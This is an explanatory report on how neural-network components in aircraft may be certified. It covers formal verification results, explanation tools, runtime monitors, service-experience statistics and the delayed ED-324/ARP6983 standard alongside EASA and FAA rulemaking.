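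Pai would treat robustness as part of generalization. In his view, if a network fails on abnormal inputs, its developers defined the operational design domain too narrowly and should include those inputs and their frequency. This works for rain and dead pixels, whose frequency engineers can estimate, but not for attacks, because an attacker chooses the most harmful input, however rare it would otherwise be.

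### What formal verification can now prove

Unlike sampling, formal verification can cover every input in a region at once. For example, the small fuel gauge network from the previous section displays max(0, *x* − 20) minus max(0, *y* − 2) plus max(0, *x* + 5*y* − 50), where *x* is the indicated quantity and *y* the nose-up angle. The last term is a fault. For *x* between 20 and 30 and *y* between 0 and 2, the expression *x* + 5*y* − 50 lies between −30 and −10, so the faulty term is always zero, as is the middle term. The display therefore equals *x* − 20, the correct reading, for all of the infinitely many inputs in that region.

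If the region extends to *x* = 60, the same expression ranges from −30 to 20, and the faulty term may be on or off. A verification program then splits the region and examines each part separately until it proves the property or finds a counterexample, such as the reading of 50 instead of 40 kilograms at *x* = 60. It would have found the fault that full structural coverage missed. However, a large network may require an enormous number of splits.

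The Statement of Concerns cited Reluplex, a verification program from 2017, as limited to small networks. Verification programs have improved considerably since then, and researchers compare them in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists eight teams, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranks 13 programs. One set of problems consists of 186 properties of aircraft collision avoidance networks, each with 300 units. The original verification runs took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three programs settled all 186 properties with less than two minutes allowed for each, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to the other 47. The winning program also proved all 18 properties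 set for an image network with 138 million parameters.

Network size alone is therefore no longer the barrier to verification, although Ladner and colleagues still call verifying neural networks an open problem. On a set of 60 problems from image classifiers, the winner solved only 63%. The organizers had picked many of these for their difficulty. Of the 60,000 problems they drew from, the same program had failed to solve about 5% within 1,000 seconds. The accuracy of the classifiers, which developers had trained specifically to be robust, is more troubling. One labeled 84% of its test images correctly, but the program could prove that the label would stay the same after small pixel changes for only 66%.

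The properties are also narrow. Most proofs about image networks start from one particular image and cover only tiny changes to it. In one set of problems, the camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimeter. Such proofs are valuable against adversarial inputs, but they don't cover images outside the set used for the proofs. They also don't cover fog, because nobody has a precise mathematical description of it. For low-dimensional inputs, such as speeds and distances, engineers can write properties that matter for safety and prove them over the whole operating range. Verification is currently much more useful for these inputs than for camera images.

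The verification programs can also be wrong. The fourth-placed program gave 94 answers that the organizers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. A manufacturer using such proofs for approval would have to show that the program was trustworthy, but the committee had not reviewed DO-330, the standard for qualifying tools. The manufacturer would also have to account for rounding on the aircraft's computer, which can make its results differ slightly from the arithmetic in the proof.

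### Who needs an explanation

The committee identified four occasions for explaining a network's output. During design, engineers want to know whether a runway detector relies on the runway or on the hangar beside it. During approval, an authority has to judge whether the developers understand their product well enough. In operation, a crew may need to decide within seconds whether to trust an output. After an incident, investigators have more time to find out what went wrong.

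An explanation that suits one of these groups may be useless to another. A crew might only need to see the detected runway outlined on the camera image, which they can compare with the view through the windshield, while an investigator would want to know which image features led to an error. The committee acknowledged that a full explanation may be neither achievable nor needed. This is sensible, but developers still have no criterion for how much explanation is enough in each case.

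Explanation tools are also open to objection because they describe a network in simpler terms and so necessarily leave something out. Engineers who rely on such a tool as evidence need assurance that it has not left out the fault. In the fuel gauge network, an accurate tool would show that at 30 kilograms in level flight, each extra kilogram in the tank adds one kilogram to the reading. This is true but does not reveal the fault. At 60 kilograms, it would show that each extra kilogram adds two, and an engineer would see the fault at once. A cruder tool that fitted one straight line from 20 to 60 kilograms would give 1.25, which does not match the network's behavior at any quantity.

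Delseny and colleagues considered using explanations as a safety monitor, so that the system would treat any output it could not explain as suspect. They thought this would be hard to apply in practice. The explanation tool would also have to run on board, so its developers would have to assure it along with the network.

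## What the report was meant to lead to and how it was received

Data checks, formal proofs and explanations each supply only part of the evidence that a network is safe. In section 6 of the Statement of Concerns, the joint SAE and EUROCAE committee outlined a route to approval that combines several kinds of evidence. Developers would start with the usual safety assessment, and the resulting assurance level would determine how thoroughly they must carry out the other activities.

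The committee wrote this outline in parallel with its catalogue of concerns, so it does not address all of them. For example, the committee never settled how accurate a sense-and-avoid classifier has to be.

### The proposed route to approval

The main new activity is learning assurance, which is development assurance adapted to data and training. Since reviewers cannot check the weights one by one, developers would justify the decisions that shaped them, such as which data they collected, how they labeled it and why they chose one network over another. This justification matters more than it does for conventional software, where a code review may catch what the process missed. EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean had already defined a learning assurance framework in a joint study, which produced the first proposed safety guidelines for machine learning in aircraft, according to Aviation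 Week's *EASA Teams On First Guidelines For Machine Learning In Aircraft*.

Architectural safeguards limit the harm when the network is wrong. A monitor is a separate, usually conventional program that checks the network's output. If the network finds the runway in camera images, the monitor could compare the result with satellite navigation and reject it if the two differ widely. An output limit restricts what the network can do, for instance by letting it change the aircraft's heading by at most two degrees at a time. Redundancy provides another way to perform the function, such as a radio landing aid.

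These safeguards are attractive because engineers can design them without understanding the network, but they must fail independently of it. Suppose the network gives a misleading position once in 1,000 approaches, and the monitor misses one such error in 1,000. If the two kinds of failure are unrelated, a misleading position gets through once in a million approaches. If a tenth of the network's errors have a cause that also makes the monitor miss them, such as a wrong entry in a runway database that both use, a misleading position gets through about once in 10,000 approaches, a hundred times as often.

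Service experience means evidence from actual operation. To support a limit of one failure in 100,000 flight hours with 95% confidence, a component must fly about 300,000 hours without a failure. A hundred aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would accumulate that in one year. For a limit of one failure in a billion hours, the same fleet would need 10,000 years. The hours also count only for the version that flew them and for similar conditions. Retraining may change the network's behavior anywhere, so a manufacturer that retrains every year would struggle to accumulate enough hours on any one version. A component also needs some other justification to enter service, unless it runs at first without affecting the flight.

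### Licensing software like a pilot

The committee suggested "licensing" software much as authorities license pilots. Mark Roboff, who chaired SAE's committee at the time, argued for this in a 2020 Aviation Week opinion article, *How To Demonstrate AI System’s Safety*. Authorities license pilots on the basis of approved training and observed performance on a check ride, the practical flying test, without examining how their brains work. Roboff compared ground school to the training data, which have to be checked for how well they represent the real world, and the check ride to the simulators and procedures that engineers use to test the trained system.

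The Statement of Concerns itself expresses doubt about licensing, with good reason, because a check ride is a small sample. Twenty-nine independent tests without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below 10%. Examiners can rely on so few tests because they know a great deal about people in general. A candidate who lands well on a gray runway will also recognize a slightly darker one, but a neural network may fail on an image that looks ordinary to a person.

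One advantage software has over pilots is that every copy of a frozen network is identical, so a manufacturer can run millions of simulated tests and apply the results to the whole fleet. But any undiscovered fault is also in the whole fleet, whereas two pilots rarely share the same weakness. Once somebody has to run millions of tests and show that they are representative, licensing looks much like the statistical testing engineers already do, and the comparison with pilots adds little.

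### Reactions from the press, the committee and researchers

Press coverage in 2021 was brief and largely descriptive. Warwick's Aviation Week article, *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*, reported that existing standards are not adequate for certifying AI in safety-critical systems and that the industry will have to develop new means of compliance. This fairly reports the main conclusion, although "not adequate" is harsher than the gap analysis, which found that many existing objectives still hold. AIN listed the contents and quoted Roboff, who called the publication "the first step on our journey" and a "critical document". Roboff had chaired SAE's committee, so he was endorsing work he was partly responsible for.

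Other committee leaders, from Airbus and Thales, said in 2021 that the report was meant to align the industry on one set of concerns. They said its findings led the committee to restrict the planned standard to offline machine learning and to divide itself into seven subgroups, most of them assigned to a stage of development, such as data management or model design. In their 2025 slides, EUROCAE and SAE International still cited the Statement of Concerns as the "industry consensus" on the challenges of machine learning. The phrase has some basis, since the committee is large and includes regulators, but it is the committee's description of its own work.

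Much of the technical literature on these problems was written by people involved in the committee's work. Christophe Gabreau, who co-chaired WG-114, helped write both the paper by Vidot and colleagues and the white paper by Delseny and colleagues. Konstantin Dmitriev, who argued that existing standards already allow learned components at level D, contributed to the committee's subgroup on model design. His more favorable view of ARP4754A shows that members were willing to disagree with the gap analysis, but it still comes from within the committee.

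Independent researchers have mostly assessed the field as a whole. In *ML meets aerospace* (2024), Luettig, Akhiat and Daw observe that commercial aircraft contained no AI components, even in their entertainment systems, and attribute the slow adoption to safety concerns. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026), from the University of the Witwatersrand in South Africa, describes current regulatory initiatives as fragmented and exploratory. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), Werner, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center build on learning assurance, an idea that goes back to EASA and Daedalean.

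The Statement of Concerns has therefore received little independent criticism. This may be because readers have to pay for it and it is not binding, and because anyone who wanted to influence the outcome had more reason to comment on the standard that followed. As a result, people who had no part in the gap analysis have done little to test it.

### A new layer between the standards

Before the standard, the committee produced a shared vocabulary in SAE International's *AIR6987 Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2024), a 25-page taxonomy of AI techniques. The committee expressly did not intend it as guidance. EUROCAE (2024) expects to keep updating it as the technology develops.

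The standard, ED-324/ARP6983, adds a layer between ARP4754, which covers whole systems, and the standards for software and hardware items. This layer covers machine learning constituents. A constituent consists of one or more models and the data processing they need to run, and developers assure these together as a single entity. It may contain several items, such as a program that prepares camera images and a chip that runs the network, or be only part of one item, such as a small network inside a larger conventional program.

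The life cycle that the committee proposed in 2021 shows how such a layer works. Suppose a company is building the runway detector:

1. The system engineers specify what the detector must do and how safely, and where it fits in the system.
2. The machine learning team turns this into data requirements, such as the sources and the number of snow images, and model requirements, such as the maximum miss rate. They validate both sets.
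3. They assemble the training, validation and test datasets. They also describe how the aircraft will prepare each image for the network, since processing a live camera feed differs from processing stored files.
4. They design and train the network, then verify it against the model requirements with the test dataset.
5. They write implementation requirements that describe the frozen network exactly and hand them, along with the test dataset, to the software or hardware team.

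The last step allows the older standards to remain in use. The software team writes a program that performs the specified arithmetic, and can trace, review and test it under DO-178C in the normal way, without having to explain why a weight has the value 0.37. Rerunning the test dataset on the aircraft's computer can show whether the network still performs as it did in the laboratory.

Whether the arithmetic gives good results must still be settled in the new layer, using data and measured performance. In their slides, EUROCAE and SAE International equate safety in machine learning with "performance at thresholds and error acceptance", and describe a deployed model as either correct or incorrect. Together, these statements mean that a "correct" network may give some wrong answers, as long as there are few enough. This is workable if the threshold comes from the safety assessment and the tests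 are representative. If the permitted wrong answers all occur at dusk, a network can meet its threshold and still be unsafe for evening flights.

### What the draft covers, excludes and postpones

The details come from draft 7, and the final text may differ. The committee finished that draft at a meeting in Brussels, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EUROCAE, SAE finalize draft standards for AI-based aeronautical products’ development and certification*.

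| Concern | Treatment in draft 7 or in planned work |
|---|---|
| Requirements that sit partly in the data | Covered by system-level requirements for performance and data quality |
| Weights that nobody can trace or review | Covered indirectly, through learning assurance and performance thresholds |
| Failures too severe for the available evidence | Excluded: no use above level C |
| Learning that continues in service | Excluded: only models frozen before deployment |
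| How crews understand and use the output | Postponed: human factors report due at the end of 2026 |
| Poisoned data and other attacks | Postponed: information security report due at the end of 2026 |
| Reinforcement learning | Postponed: report due by the end of June 2027 |

The most important restriction is the ceiling at level C (or its equivalents for ground systems, AL 3 and SWAL 2). Developers still carry out the safety assessment, and if it assigns the component a higher level, they cannot use the standard. The ceiling matches the evidence, since the methods available to developers begin to fail at around that level. It also excludes the autonomous flight systems that Roboff had in mind.

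EUROCAE and SAE International state the ceiling for the individual item, whose level can be lower than that of the function it serves, so the restriction is looser than it first appears. ARP4754A allows this when a catastrophe would require two independent parts to fail. Developers may then assign level A to one part and a level as low as C to the other. A level C network could in principle help to land an aircraft if a conventional level A component could prevent an accident by itself. This gives manufacturers a strong incentive to invest in such monitors and makes the monitors' independence critical.

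Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, does not fit the draft because there are no labeled answers. Engineers can count how often a runway detector disagrees with labeled images, but for a program that has learned to steer around storms, there may be no single right route to compare with.

The postponed work is also at an early stage. According to EUROCAE, the reports on human factors and information security will assess concerns, and the one on reinforcement learning will include a gap analysis. The committee is about as far along on these subjects as it was on machine learning in general when it published the Statement of Concerns. EUROCAE's security group, WG-72, is helping, but developers who need guidance on poisoned data could wait years. The human factors subgroup focuses on end users, so the explanations that accident investigators need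 may fall outside its work.

### Six years of target dates

In 2020 Roboff expected the committee to have a means of compliance by the autumn of 2022. A year later, the leaders from Airbus and Thales were aiming for mid-2023 and called the schedule very ambitious for a new technology and a standard that covers both aircraft and ground systems. By mid-2025 the target listed on the working group's EUROCAE page was the end of that year. In August 2025 the committee told the FAA that it planned to publish in June 2026.

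The volume of comments explains at least some of the delay. SAE's first ballot, which closed in April 2025, drew about 1,800. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324*, dated 1 August 2025, then invited anyone, including non-members, to review the draft until mid-September. SAE planned a second ballot for March 2026.

ED-324/ARP6983 had still not appeared by early December 2026. In late October, EUROCAE listed it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes it as the first international standard of its kind, which will be true only if no one else completes a comparable standard first. The collection of worked use cases, meant to show developers how to apply the standard, has slipped from the second quarter of 2026 to mid-2027, so early users will probably not have it.

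The title has also changed and now describes the scope more accurately. It went from a "process standard" for products "implementing AI" in the consultation draft to "considerations" for systems "implemented with machine learning" in the October listing.

Other groups are already planning for machine learning. EUROCAE's working group on remote towers, where controllers watch a distant airport through cameras, is considering machine learning for visual tracking as it revises its standard.

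### The European and American authorities

Once published, ED-324 can serve as a means of compliance only if an aviation authority accepts it. EASA is writing Europe's rules at the same time, and in November 2025 it published its first regulatory proposal on AI. The proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthiness and responds to the European Union's AI Act. EASA intends the framework to cover the aviation domains named in the Act first and others later. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet responded to them in September. A second proposal will apply the framework to individual areas of aviation. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that EASA planned to issue it in 2026.

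EASA's work is broader than the committee's. The first proposal includes human factors and ethics, which ED-324 does not cover, so a manufacturer would need further evidence even if EASA accepted the standard in full. EASA has also moved ahead on technology with a draft third issue of its concept paper, which contains technical guidance on AI. The draft, released in June 2026, added reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems that reason with explicit rules) and "advanced automation", where the human user may be elsewhere or absent (EASA, 2026). EASA also managed MLEAP, a two-year research project that Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out with funding from the European Union's Horizon Europe program. Its aim was to identify concrete means of compliance for learning assurance, which suggests that developers could not tell from the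 concept alone what to do.

The FAA formally took up the subject in about 2022 and has started with particular applications. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance concentrates on the evidence needed for each use, with broader standards to follow. A company with a novel design can raise it through an issue paper, in which the FAA and the applicant record a certification question and work out how to resolve it. This lets the FAA learn from real products before it commits to general rules, but applicants cannot know in advance what evidence will be enough, and one company's agreement may be of little help to the next. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a research report in the US transportation department's library, covers work done between 2021 and 2024 and describes continuing uncertainty about how to certify such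 systems with confidence.
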